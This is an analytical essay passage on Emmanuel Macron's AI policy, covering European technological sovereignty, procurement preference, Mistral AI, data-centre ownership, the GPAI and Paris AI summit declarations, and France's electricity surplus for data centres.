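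Europe can also lose a supplier for reasons unrelated to European rules. In June 2026 the United States restricted foreigners' access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude. A member of parliament told the government that tools used all over Europe had stopped working overnight (Albertini, *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*). Alternatives were still scarce, Mukherjee and Marchandon reported for Reuters in *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France*. The models were back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

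The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but legal sovereignty was no help against it. Although the EU can fine a company for selling a dangerous model, it can't make an American company sell a model that Washington has told it to withhold. This example supports Macron's argument better than any in his speeches.

Macron had used a weaker example at the summit in Berlin in November 2025. Cloudflare, an American company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a large outage that day, and he said it showed the need for agreement on European safeguards, according to heise online's *Sovereignty Summit*. But a French company with as many customers could have broken down in the same way, so an accident like that is a reason to have several suppliers, whatever their nationality.

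Berggruen and Gardels compare Macron's ambition with that of Charles de Gaulle, who concluded in the 1950s that France needed its own nuclear weapons to act independently of Washington and Moscow. The comparison fits a substitute model quite well, because France's arsenal deters without being the largest. But an AI developer, unlike a nuclear arsenal, needs customers. It has to keep training new models or its product will soon be obsolete, and sales must fund that training unless the state pays for it indefinitely.

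### From "insane" to "buy European"

On CNBC in May 2024, Macron called it "insane" that the giants came only from China and the United States. He named Mistral AI as a company that could become a large European player, which he thought would also be good for the American industry. He did not ask anyone to favour European suppliers. Asked about the Chinese-owned app TikTok, he said Europe was "neutral in terms of technology, nationality, and players" and would punish a platform only for what it did.

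"I do urge the European players to buy European," Macron said on 10 February 2025, at the close of the first day of the Paris summit. He immediately reassured the American and Asian companies in the room that he had nothing against their products. He argued that Americans, Chinese and Indians prefer a very good product made at home, and called this "a good reflex". He had just praised Peugeot and Citroën for reaching an agreement with Mistral AI that day. The next day he said every country should have independence. He rejected "any subjugation" and called for "just and open access" to AI for the whole planet, according to Anadolu Agency's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025).

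French companies showed some interest in this. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand reported that by June 2025 a government campaign called *Je choisis la French Tech* ("I choose French Tech") had counted more than €1 billion in purchases by large French companies from start-ups. One of its showpieces was a €100 million partnership between Mistral AI and the shipping company CMA CGM. The state was also about to give 10,000 civil servants Mistral's assistant, Le Chat.

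The VivaTech announcement that June went further. Mistral AI, which had until then only developed models, would open a cloud service, Mistral Compute, in early 2026 and compete with Amazon and Microsoft. The service would run on Nvidia's processors, and Macron called the partnership a "gamechanger". He said he still wanted to work with American, Chinese and Korean suppliers, but that Europe should "choose this cooperation, not be dependent on them". He also gave a dinner for Huang at the Élysée to mark the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Europe Seeks AI Independence to Avoid Tech 'Colony'* (2025).

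At VivaTech Macron also spoke of eventually making two-nanometre chips in France. Smaller numbers indicate newer, denser chips. The goal was very ambitious, given that the French state had promised €2.9 billion for a plant at Crolles, near Grenoble, that would make chips of 18 to 30 nanometres. Dalmont writes that even this project has stalled. Macron acknowledged that France might need investment from Taiwan's TSMC or South Korea's Samsung, according to Kaohoon International's *Macron Champions French Advanced Chipmaking Bid to Become European Tech Hub*. If they did invest, the most advanced chips made in France would come from a foreign-owned factory.

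Macron hardened the appeal to buy European on 18 November 2025, at a Berlin summit convened by the French and German digital ministries (German Federal Government, *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*, 2025). AFP's *Macron urges Europe to cut reliance on US, Chinese tech giants* (2025) reported that he described Europe's wish to design its own products as "a refusal of being a vassal" and said that European preference should become "our guiding principle, starting with public procurement". He also said that Europe could not delegate its democracy to the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies. He still placed Europe between the United States and China, but the companies he named as a concern were all American.

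A week later, he told business leaders at Adopt AI in Paris, "We have to stop being naïve." He wanted the EU to apply sovereignty criteria when choosing sites and operators for its AI gigafactories, the very large computing centres it planned to support. He also repeated his call for a European preference in public purchasing, according to Science|Business' *Europe must be less naïve and support homegrown technologies*.

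In February a company could ignore Macron, but a preference for European suppliers in public purchasing would bind every ministry and hospital it covered. According to Dalmont, the French state spends €179 billion a year on purchases, about a tenth of it on digital products, and European law forbids it to favour French suppliers. Macron wanted to favour European ones, so he would have to persuade other governments to help change the law.

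He justified the change by saying that the EU was the only place in the world with a "non-European preference de facto". That is an exaggeration, since no rule requires French ministries to buy from Microsoft. But Dalmont reports that American products dominate the catalogue of UGAP, the state's central purchasing body. A ministry whose staff have used Microsoft's software for twenty years will probably renew it without considering alternatives, which can keep new suppliers out as effectively as a rule would.

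The call for European preference came eighteen months after the phrase "neutral in terms of nationality". The two positions are compatible, because a government can enforce the same rules on everyone and still choose whom to buy from. But a preference requires officials to decide which products are European, which is hard to do for AI.

### A French model on American chips

Mistral AI trains its models on American hardware. To depend less on the large cloud companies, it has begun to build its own computing centre, with 18,000 Nvidia chips, according to the Paris School of Economic Warfare's *Rapport Sommet de l'IA* (2026). At VivaTech, Macron described the planned cloud service as "European content", produced on European soil and operated by European talent. That description fit nearly everything except the American chips, which were the most expensive part.

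This case satisfies legal sovereignty, because Mistral AI is fully subject to European law. It can also satisfy cultural sovereignty, since people in Paris choose the training data and the languages. Industrial sovereignty is only partial. If the United States stopped chip exports, the chips already in Mistral's centre and the company's existing models would keep working, but it could not easily get better chips for future models. A French customer of Mistral is still much safer than one who uses an American model over the internet and can lose access overnight. The restrictions of June 2026 applied to Anthropic's models, so they did not affect businesses that used Mistral's.

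Requiring Europe to use its own chips would also hold it to a standard the United States could not meet. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes the most advanced ones in Taiwan with machines from ASML, a Dutch company with no real competitor, so the United States depends on Europe too. Macron's own standard, that Europe should choose its partners, is more useful, and France did badly by it in 2025. Nvidia's closest rivals were also American, so France could choose between suppliers but could hardly find one outside the United States.

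### Microsoft and the shareholders

Microsoft's €15 million investment in Mistral AI in February 2024 was tiny for a company already worth about €2 billion and gave Microsoft no control, so it was less of a defeat for French independence than it looked. The distribution agreement in the same deal mattered more, because a developer that sells through a larger company's cloud may never get to know its customers, and the larger company can promote someone else's model.

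Andrew Ross Sorkin of CNBC asked Macron whether he would let Microsoft buy Mistral AI outright. Macron did not promise to block a sale, but said he would "prefer" the company to grow independently. He complained that technology giants had bought more innovative companies to "digest" them before they could become a threat.

The deal did not affect legal sovereignty and may have helped European culture a little by bringing a French model to more users. Its effect on industrial sovereignty was mixed, because the company stayed in French hands but relied partly on a competitor to reach its customers. That dependence is a good reason for the company's decision to start its own cloud service.

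In New Delhi in February 2026, Macron mentioned Mistral AI's €12 billion valuation and named three European companies in connection with it: ASML, the German software company SAP and CMA CGM. (Digital Watch's transcript has ASML as "an SML".) He left out Mistral's American investors, including the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz, which led its first two funding rounds, and Nvidia, its chip supplier.

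Whether that matters depends on what the shareholders can do. A minority investor in Silicon Valley takes a share of the profits but usually can't move the company to California. Mistral AI, the company that Macron most wanted the preference to help, would qualify if officials defined a European company by who controls it, but not if they required all of its capital to be European.

### Data centres with foreign owners

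Dalmont estimates that more than 70 percent of the private investment Macron announced at the Paris summit came from outside Europe, chiefly from the Canadian investor Brookfield, the United Arab Emirates and American companies including Microsoft and Amazon. Ataman and Quest reported that Macron told CNN American and Gulf money would be essential, and that Europe had to stop its savings from "leaking" to the United States.

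A foreign-owned data centre near Paris needs a French permit and French electricity, and French inspectors can enter it. For most purposes, that satisfies legal sovereignty. The exception is data held by American operators, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets prosecutors demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even when the servers are abroad. An Emirati-owned data centre raises the same problem only if an American company runs the machines. At UNESCO, Macron called for an agreement with Washington under the CLOUD Act to protect the rights of both Europeans and Americans over their data.

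Industrial sovereignty depends less on the nationality of a data centre's owner than on who decides how its computers are used. If Amazon fills a French data centre with its own customers' work, France gets tax revenue, some jobs and a large user of electricity. The AI campus planned by the Emirati fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral AI and Nvidia has a better claim to strengthen French sovereignty. The partners want it to cover everything from the design of models to their use, according to their press release, *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI et NVIDIA* (2025). A French developer and the French state are among the founders, although their influence will depend on how the partners share the votes and the computing time.

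None of these buildings does anything for cultural sovereignty unless somebody uses them to train a model that serves French speakers better.

### Protection, dependence and weaker rules

On CNBC, Macron rejected the view, common in Washington, that Europe regulates American technology companies to hold them back. He compared them to a European bank in the United States, which has to follow American rules and would never expect an exemption. This defence of legal sovereignty is convincing, provided that European companies face the same rules.

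That argument doesn't work for European preference, which treats suppliers differently because of where they come from. Macron defends the preference by saying that China and the United States do the same. That explains why he thinks Europe is at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that a preference would make Europeans better off. If an American system finds more tumours than a French one, a hospital that buys the French one for the sake of independence will miss tumours it could have found.

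At Adopt AI Macron softened the point for private companies, asking them to buy European when a "competitive" product exists. This preference makes a difference mainly when the European product is somewhat worse, more expensive or less well known, since buyers need little persuasion to choose one that is just as good and just as cheap. The best arguments for buying it anyway are that doing so insures against another June 2026, or that it temporarily helps young companies that will improve once they have customers. Either could justify paying 5 percent more, but not twice as much. Macron didn't say how large a premium he would accept.

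At the same event, Philippe Aghion, who had co-chaired Macron's AI commission, said he too feared that American giants would dominate AI as they had dominated cloud services. But he recommended competition policy, including support for open-source models and closer attention to how mergers affect innovation. One advantage over European preference is that nobody has to define a European company. A model that a company has already downloaded also stays on its computers whatever a foreign government decides. But the model will become outdated, and Europe would still depend on someone else to release the next one.

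Some business leaders thought France and Germany were being too timid. Jan Oetjen, who runs the Berlin hardware company Fritz, urged them to act "uncompromisingly and, if necessary, alone", according to heise online's *European Digital Summit*.

Dalmont objects that all this is still dependence, and describes France as a "tenant" in a digital system that foreign powers own. He is largely right about chips and many of the data centres. He is less convincing about the system as a whole, because a country can own very little of a system and still keep it running in a crisis. Macron replied that the United States and China would not necessarily dominate. "Hegemony from any quarter is not a fatality," he said in New Delhi, using "fatality" in the French sense of something inevitable. He argued that India had chosen small models that run on a phone and Europe had chosen large ones, but that both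 had chosen independence. This made the third way a project for several countries, which is more realistic than expecting France to replace every foreign supplier on its own.

The most damaging criticism of the original third way is that sovereignty has become a reason to weaken safeguards. In Berlin, Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised to ease digital rules and reduce Europe's reliance on American companies, according to AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025). "We have to innovate before regulating," Macron said there. In 2018, regulation set the European path apart. If Europe drops the rules to compete, the main difference left is the nationality of the owners. A national champion can also make a government less willing to regulate, as the French position on foundation models in 2023 suggests.

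Macron has a partial answer, because much of the simplification he asked for at Adopt AI has nothing to do with safety or rights. He wanted a "28th regime", an optional set of company rules valid throughout the EU, and a digital market without internal barriers. He compared those barriers to tariffs that Europeans had imposed on themselves. Aghion added that heavy regulation favours large incumbents, who know how to deal with it, over new companies. That is a reason to simplify paperwork for small companies, but not to loosen the rules for the largest American ones.

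By February 2026 Macron sounded more like he had in 2018. He told the New Delhi summit that some "misinformed friends" were wrong to think Europe was "blindly focused on regulation". He said Europe was a place for innovation and investment but also a safe one, and that "safe spaces win in the long run". Four months later the European Parliament voted to postpone some of the rules meant to make Europe safe, the duties on high-risk AI.

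## An international body for AI: from the "IPCC for AI" to the Paris declaration

One of Macron's earliest proposals on AI was for a world body of experts. At the Collège de France in March 2018, he called for independent global expertise modelled on the IPCC, the climate panel.

The IPCC reviews published research rather than doing its own, and it makes no rules. Every five to seven years, hundreds of scientists report what the evidence supports and how confident they are in it. Government delegates then approve the summary with them line by line. The scientists can tell governments how much warming to expect from a given quantity of emissions, but not how much to emit, which governments negotiate separately at the UN climate conferences. The procedure is slow, but a government that has approved the summary finds it hard to dispute the science in those negotiations.

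An AI panel modelled on the IPCC might report how often face recognition misidentifies people of different backgrounds, and leave each parliament to decide whether the police should use it.

Macron said at UNESCO in November 2018 that he wanted a panel with a "large scope" that would work with top scientists, civil society and the innovators in his audience. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, would help follow the work, especially on innovation. UNESCO would support it on ethics, without which he thought there could be no genuine IPCC for AI. He promised to invite leading specialists in mid-2019, during France's presidency of the G7, to lay the panel's foundations.

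The ethical part was a departure from the climate model, because measurement can settle how fast the sea is rising but not whether a state may scan the faces in a crowd. A world panel on ethics would probably either repeat the disagreements between governments or fall back on principles vague enough for all of them to accept. More than 90 organisations had already proposed ethical principles for AI by the end of 2019, according to Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019), which calls the guidelines that G7 and G20 leaders approved that year "extremely vague".

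Macron had good reason to include innovators, because the companies that build AI hold much of the best evidence about it, whereas climate scientists work largely from public records. A panel would know too little without those companies, but if they joined, they would be helping to assess their own products. Speed was another difficulty, since experts who started in 2018 and worked at the IPCC's pace would have reported in about 2024, using many studies from before ChatGPT.

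### From a panel to a partnership

Macron had already found a partner in Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. The two announced a joint statement on AI in June 2018, just before the G7 summit in Canada. In December, the Canadian and French governments published a mandate for an "International Panel on Artificial Intelligence", a name that still recalled the climate panel.

The plan was fairly detailed by May 2019, when French and Canadian ministers presented it in Paris. Their joint press release, *Canada and France work with international community* (French government, 2019), set out plans for a "global reference point on AI" with a steering committee, working groups, a secretariat and a yearly meeting of experts. Participants would commit to ten shared values, among them human rights, transparency and the protection of democratic institutions. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United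 Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest. Together with France and Canada, they included every G7 member except the United States.

The ministers wanted to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August, but the American government would not agree. Its officials objected that the panel would be bureaucratic, duplicate the OECD's work and encourage heavy regulation that held back innovation. The point about duplication was reasonable, since the OECD had drafted the principles the G20 had just endorsed and was building a database of AI policies from a survey of 45 countries.

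By the time of the Global Forum on AI for Humanity in Paris in October 2019, the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Macron told the forum that its aim was "to foster debate and hopefully reach a consensus on key issues", a more modest task than assessing the evidence. He announced that INRIA would coordinate the French side.

Geist, who attended, complained that the organisers of a global forum had "neglected to invite the globe". He found no speakers based in Africa or Latin America, and none from Asia except Japan. In a panel on bias in AI, a speaker cited a study in which face recognition failed on 1 percent of white men and 35 percent of minority women. The next panel consisted of seven men. Large technology companies were nearly absent too. Thales and Siemens sent representatives, and two speakers had ties to laboratories run by Facebook and Microsoft. Macron criticised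 the global technology companies and the researchers who work for them in his address.

A scientific panel drawn from Europe and North America could get its facts right and still easily miss how a system fails in Lagos or Lima, because experts tend to study the problems they come across. Governments elsewhere would also have an excuse to ignore its findings. The companies' absence was at least as damaging, because they held much of the knowledge the experts needed.

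Other governments also had doubts. Japan had expressed interest in May, but in November its vice-minister for innovation policy, Koichi Akaishi, told Science|Business that it was not taking part in the negotiations because the idea was "not so clear for us at the moment". He suggested that UNESCO might do the job, since its members came from all over the world. The International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization had also started work on AI.

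The United States dropped its opposition in May 2020, when the G7's science and technology ministers agreed to launch the partnership. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, presented membership as a way for democracies to counter China's uses of AI. The partnership launched in June with 15 founding members. *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a notice from the French chamber of commerce in Singapore, lists them as Canada, France, Australia, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. India and Mexico made the group a little broader than Geist's forum, but it had no member from Africa or South America.

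### What got lost

The new body had four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Its experts would also look at how AI could help fight COVID-19. They were to support research and practical projects, but no group had the climate panel's central task of regularly reviewing the whole field and telling governments what is known.

The OECD provided the secretariat, and centres in Paris and Montreal supported the experts. UNESCO, which Macron had wanted to handle the ethical questions, had no role. Ministers sat on the governing council. Governments also run the IPCC, but it has kept more independence because its scientists write a report, and governments that want to change the summary have to argue with them about the evidence.

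China was also missing. American hostility is one explanation, but Macron had also chosen to leave China out. He told the 2019 forum that "it is impossible to leave the floor to private players, or to some governments" without shared values. Democracies can agree on more among themselves, and they could hardly have written a text on protecting democratic institutions with China, but they can't speak for the world. The climate panel includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, which is partly why its findings carry weight in negotiations.

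Macron no longer compared the partnership to the IPCC when he addressed its first summit in December 2020. He told the experts that their work on biased algorithms or the misuse of data was preventing and correcting the harms he had listed. By then the United States, the last G7 country to join, had won a seat on the steering committee.

The partnership was a separate organisation for four years, until its members merged it with the OECD's work on AI at a meeting in New Delhi in July 2024. The combined group of 44 countries kept the name GPAI. The merger more or less settled the argument in favour of the United States, which had complained in 2019 that the OECD was already doing this work.

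### "At the appropriate scale, meaning the global one"

By 2024, Macron was talking about global rules as well as global expertise. In May, he told CNBC that AI needed regulation "at the appropriate scale, meaning the global one". He could have meant that Europe's rules were too weak because they applied only within its borders, or that Europe should wait for everyone else.

Some problems need worldwide rules. In *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?*, an Ifri study published just before the Paris summit, de Roucy-Rochegonde (2025) argues that AI companies have suppliers and customers in many countries, so governments can only regulate them internationally. She also warns that separate initiatives could leave companies with inconsistent rules. Her argument is strong for a model that anyone can download. If a developer in a country without rules releases a model that can plan an attack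 on a hospital's network, a French law will not stop a criminal from using it on a hospital in Lille. The argument is much weaker for software that sorts job applications in Lille, because the employer, the applicants and the labour inspectors are all in France. The appropriate scale of regulation depends on the harm, and for many of the harms Macron had named since 2018, it is national or European.

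Much evidence suggests that he was looking for a reason to wait. France had been the last government to accept the AI Act, only three months before the interview. Pouget (2024) writes in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, that France "almost sank" the law and signed international declarations about grave dangers while playing those dangers down. The AI commission that Macron's government appointed had largely dismissed the risks from the most powerful models as hype. Its members suspected that talk of these risks served to justify rules that would keep newcomers out. They saw an American order on reporting when foreigners train powerful models as an attempt to slow foreign AI and help American companies dominate. A government that takes this view has little reason to want strong global rules on such models. The commission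 did worry about other things, including the concentration of power, job disruption and the loss of languages.

Macron's conditions also made delay likely. He told CNBC that the United States and China would have to take part, so either could block the plan by refusing. Two days earlier, in a speech at the Élysée, he had listed five areas in which France had to fight its AI "battle": talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and, last, governance (Davies 2024, *Macron announces new investments in tech*). The order is weak evidence that governance was a low priority, but the speech also contained money and targets for training and nothing comparable for governance.

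But Macron had asked for international cooperation in 2018, five years before Mistral AI existed and three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so he can't have invented the idea to protect a French company from a European law. France also did some of the diplomatic work, publishing a joint declaration on AI governance with China in early May 2024. Pouget thinks China and India found France a more reliable and less judgmental partner than the United States or the EU.

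Macron also kept calling for international rules after the quarrel over the AI Act had ended. At the close of the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June 2026, he called for stronger regulation to keep advanced systems away from authoritarian regimes and from individuals who could threaten "our cybersecurity or our societies", according to Ghana News Agency's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026). Shortly before, Washington had made Anthropic restrict foreigners' access to its best models. Europe's rules on large models were due to become enforceable six weeks after the summit, so his appeal could not have been a way to delay them. But the European Parliament had voted the day before he spoke to postpone the duties on high-risk AI, a delay much in line with what he had been asking for.

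The most likely explanation is that Macron sincerely wanted common rules but did not want Europe to carry the burden before its competitors did. Those wishes are compatible, but if other countries refuse, Europe must either regulate first or do without rules. In 2018 he had been proud that Europe went first with the GDPR and that other countries were copying it. He did not explain in any of these later statements why the same method would fail for AI, or what Europe should do until other countries agreed.

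By Évian, Macron's proposal had also become less global. He announced that "several democratic powers" would build a platform for common standards, including on cybersecurity, a plan close to the GPAI of 2020.

### The Paris declaration

The AI Action Summit of February 2025 was Macron's best chance to get an agreement. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts it with the Bletchley summit, where the British limited attendance to 100 people from 30 countries. Paris received more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, which helped France attract investors but made consensus harder to reach.

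On 11 February the Élysée released the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The signatories set themselves six priorities:

- making AI accessible, so as to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries
- keeping AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation and avoiding the concentration of the market in a few companies
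- steering AI towards good effects on jobs
- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet"
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

The practical measures were few. Nine countries founded a platform for AI in the public interest, the International Energy Agency would help track AI's energy use, and a network of observatories would study its effects on work. On safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary promises that companies had made there, but accepted no binding rules. A footnote restricts the statement to civil uses, so it does not cover the military systems that Macron had praised in front of French soldiers three weeks earlier.

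The signatories also recommitted to an independent scientific panel on AI at the United Nations. The UN General Assembly created that panel in August 2025, with 40 experts and a yearly report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The IPCC works on the same principle, and the new panel is much closer to what Macron had asked for in 2018 than GPAI was. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Bletchley, had already begun to review the science. The Paris statement mentions GPAI only in its list of signatories, under its French initials.

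The Élysée's first list of signatories has 73 entries and includes Estonia twice. Fifty-seven are countries, including China, seven African states and four from Latin America. The others are international organisations, research institutes, non-profit groups and one company, Hugging Face. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs, while Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* gives "around a hundred" countries, probably a confusion with the number that attended. By any of these counts, the Paris declaration had more signatories than those of the Bletchley summit (29) and the Seoul summit (11).

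Geist's 2019 criticism no longer applied, but the broader agreement relied on vague wording. China, Nigeria and Switzerland could easily agree that AI should be trustworthy because they did not have to define the word. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for no more summits and concentrating on the UN bodies and GPAI instead, given the lack of tangible results.

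### Why Washington and London refused

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. Agence Europe reports that Britain also cited the "national interest". The complaint about clarity was fair, although the declaration Britain had drafted at Bletchley was not binding either.

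The American government gave no official reason for not signing the declaration. According to CSIS, it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. No redrafting would have satisfied both the United States and Britain, because the clearer commitments that the British government said were missing would have given the Americans more to object to.

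Speaking on stage for the American government, Vice-President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He said that the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, imposed heavy costs on small companies, and that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). He also warned countries against cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, without naming China.

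Vance did not reject international rules altogether. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* reports that he called in the speech for "international regulatory regimes that foster the creation of AI technology". That sounds close to Macron's talk of rules at a global scale, but it shows the weakness of that slogan, since countries can agree on the scale of regulation and still want opposite things from it.

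### Macron's answer on 11 February

As Macron had promised investors the evening before, he took up regulation in his closing address. Vance had already left by then, Hallam reports.

According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *REPLAY*, Macron drew three messages from the summit: it was time to innovate and accelerate, the world had to build trust in AI, and international governance mattered. NDTV's *"Need Rules" for AI development, Says French President Emmanuel Macron* (2025), an agency story, treats his line "We need these rules for AI to move forward" as a rebuff to Vance. In Agence Europe's report, the remark follows a paragraph about Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, and reads as if it were his. The Standard's *Vance puts Europe China on notice over AI regulation* quotes Macron calling global rules "the foundation, alongside innovation and acceleration", of AI's lasting success.

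His reasoning repeated his 2018 argument about trust. "If we break this trust, then AI will divide the world," he said, predicting that within a few years many citizens would say, "We do not want this", according to Anadolu Agency. He asked for a framework that would protect privacy and creativity and prevent the use of AI for "mass control or destruction". Like Vance, he also said he wanted to cut red tape.

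Even if the trust argument works, it doesn't justify global rules. A patient in Marseille trusts a scanner because French and European authorities have approved it, and her trust is unlikely to depend on the rules in Texas. To justify world governance, Macron needed to point to harms that cross borders, such as mass destruction or a wave of fake videos made abroad. Mass control is a harder case because the government that would have to enforce a ban is often the one exercising the control. China, for example, signed the Paris declaration without giving up any of its surveillance.

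The speech suggests that Macron was still interested in regulation. He defended rules to heads of government immediately after the vice-president of the leading AI power had attacked regulation, and while Macron was trying to attract American money. But CSIS noted that when he described Europe's model to investors the evening before, he mentioned intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, and left out fundamental rights and safety, which had been central to the EU's approach since 2020.

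The US position hardened after the summit. Kratsios, who had brought the United States into GPAI in 2020, was now the president's science adviser. In September 2025 he told the UN that his government rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

### Current AI

The summit's most concrete result was a foundation called Current AI, which took on the public-interest platform described in the declaration. It started with $400 million from the French government, philanthropic foundations and companies, and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The founding countries named in the Paris statement are Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India.

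Current AI pays for things that companies have little reason to provide, such as open data, tools for auditing models and software in languages with few paying customers. For example, a company might use a speech model for a small language in northern Nigeria if a foundation had financed it, even if the company could never recover the cost of building one itself. This work is useful, but it neither provides expertise like the IPCC's nor regulates AI. Its $400 million was also less than half of one percent of the private investment that Macron celebrated at the summit.

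A year later, in New Delhi, Macron could point to a first result, an open hardware tool for translating into Indian languages and dialects.

### New Delhi, February 2026

At the AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026, Macron said he intended to keep shaping "the rules of the game" with India and other allies. He based the alliance on shared values, naming science, the rule of law, global balance and "efficient multilateralism", according to the transcript published by Digital Watch. Free Malaysia Today's *Macron tells AI summit he’s determined to ‘shape rules’ with allies* (2026) contrasted these words with Vance's warning the year before.

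He was brief about rules, asking for "appropriate rules to prevent abuse and protect all our citizens" in a list that also included funding and partnerships. He spoke at more length about access, saying that no country should have to serve only as a market where foreign companies sell their models and download its citizens' data. France would promote this vision through its presidency of the G7, and he expected India to do the same through its presidency of BRICS. Because BRICS includes China and Russia, this gave him an indirect channel to the Chinese government, something GPAI had never had.

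Macron was most specific about children. He said that children should not be exposed online to anything the law forbids them to see in the real world, and he made protecting them from AI and "digital abuse" a priority for the G7. In January French lawmakers had passed a bill to ban social media for under-15s, but the Senate had yet to vote on it. He named Greece and Spain as partners and invited India to join what he called a coalition of the willing. France was not waiting for the United States or China on child protection, although he had told CNBC that both would have to take part in regulating AI.

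## "Plug, baby, plug": the Paris summit speech of February 2025

Macron gave a sales pitch at the Grand Palais on the evening of 10 February 2025, the first day of the AI Action Summit and the day before the Paris declaration came out. Ministers and European commissioners attended, but he spoke mainly to the founders and investors in the audience, and told them why they should "choose Europe and France for AI".

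Macron began in French by talking about progress. The Grand Palais dates from 1900, when, he said, France and Europe still embraced progress, and he wanted to restore that confidence. He then turned to the €109 billion of promised investment and assured his listeners that creativity would remain human. After switching to English, he listed France's attractions: its talent, its sites for data centres, its electricity, the links between its large companies and its start-ups (where he made his appeal to buy European), and its start-ups in fields such as health care. He finished by talking about faster procedures, ending with the words "Let's rush".

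Because he put off "smart regulation" and the public interest until the next day, the people who would pay for the data centres heard almost nothing about what France might ask of them in return. The technology newsletter cafetech, in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, described the summit as a vast promotion of France, skilfully staged by the Élysée. That is fair to the first evening. (Researchers who worry about AI's gravest dangers had a separate complaint about the summit.)

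### The interview of 9 February

Macron had said much of this the night before, in an interview on the public television channel France 2. He announced the €109 billion and called it the French equivalent of Stargate, the $500 billion plan of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX to build data centres in the United States. On the environment, he said that American data centres used oil and gas, whereas nuclear power made the French ones "clean". He added that the data centres would not take electricity from households because France exported it, according to Piquard's *Le Monde* article *IA* (2025).

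Macron also said that France had no plans to ban the Chinese firm DeepSeek, China's state broadcaster CGTN reported in *Macron unveils 109 billion-euro AI investment for France* (2025).

Macron used the electricity surplus to reassure bill payers on television, and a day later he offered it to investors, saying, "Electricity is available, you can plug, it's ready."

### The slogan and the surplus

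Donald Trump had returned to the White House three weeks earlier, promising to "drill, baby, drill" for oil and gas. Macron told the investors that a "good friend" across the ocean used that phrase, but that in France "there is no need to drill, it's just 'plug, baby, plug'". Behind the joke was an argument:

1. AI needs a great deal of electricity.
2. France produces more than it uses, nearly all of it without fossil fuels.
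3. So companies can run data centres there right away, without heating the climate or leaving anyone else short.

Macron said that nuclear power supplied more than 75 percent of French electricity and that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours (TWh) the year before.

The nuclear figure was too high. AEGE's *Newsletter Energ'IE n°4* put the share at 70 percent, and in 2024 it was closer to two-thirds. The argument still holds, because hydropower, wind and solar bring the low-carbon share to 95 percent, according to Business France's *Make France an AI powerhouse* (2025), the official dossier for investors at the summit. French electricity produced 21.3 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2024, compared with an EU average of 292 grams in 2023.

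The export figure of 90 TWh was about right, since net exports were 89 TWh according to the dossier. Engineers rate data centres by power, in megawatts or gigawatts (GW), so comparing the exports with a data centre's demand requires dividing them by time. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, 90 TWh averages 10.3 GW, roughly the output of ten large reactors running continuously.

The projects in the dossier needed much less. The Emirati campus and a supercomputer planned by the British company Fluidstack would take 1 GW each. Data4, a developer owned by Brookfield, wanted to treble its 500 megawatts (MW) to 1,500. Digital Realty had 666 MW, Sesterce was aiming for 600, Prologis for 400 and the Swedish company Evroc for about 300. Together that makes about 5.5 GW, some of it already in use. If all of these data centres ran flat out all year, they would use 48 TWh, just over half of what France exported.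 (They would need far more than the "1 gigawatt of dedicated nuclear power" that Nover (2025), in *France's nuclear power supply to fuel AI*, gives for the whole €109 billion. In the dossier, a gigawatt is what Fluidstack alone was planning.)

On yearly totals, then, Macron was right, with room to spare.

### What the average hides

Electricity has to be available when people use it. Many French homes have electric heating, so national demand rises by about 2.4 GW for each degree the temperature falls on a winter evening. A drop of ten degrees adds 24 GW, more than twice the average surplus. Data centres draw much the same power day and night, so they would still need their 5.5 GW on such an evening, when France may well be importing electricity. The surplus also varies from year to year. In 2022, when many reactors were out of service for repairs, France imported more electricity than it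 exported.

Operators could ease the problem by pausing the training of a model for a few hours on the coldest evenings. They would need a good reason, because their chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and earn nothing while idle.

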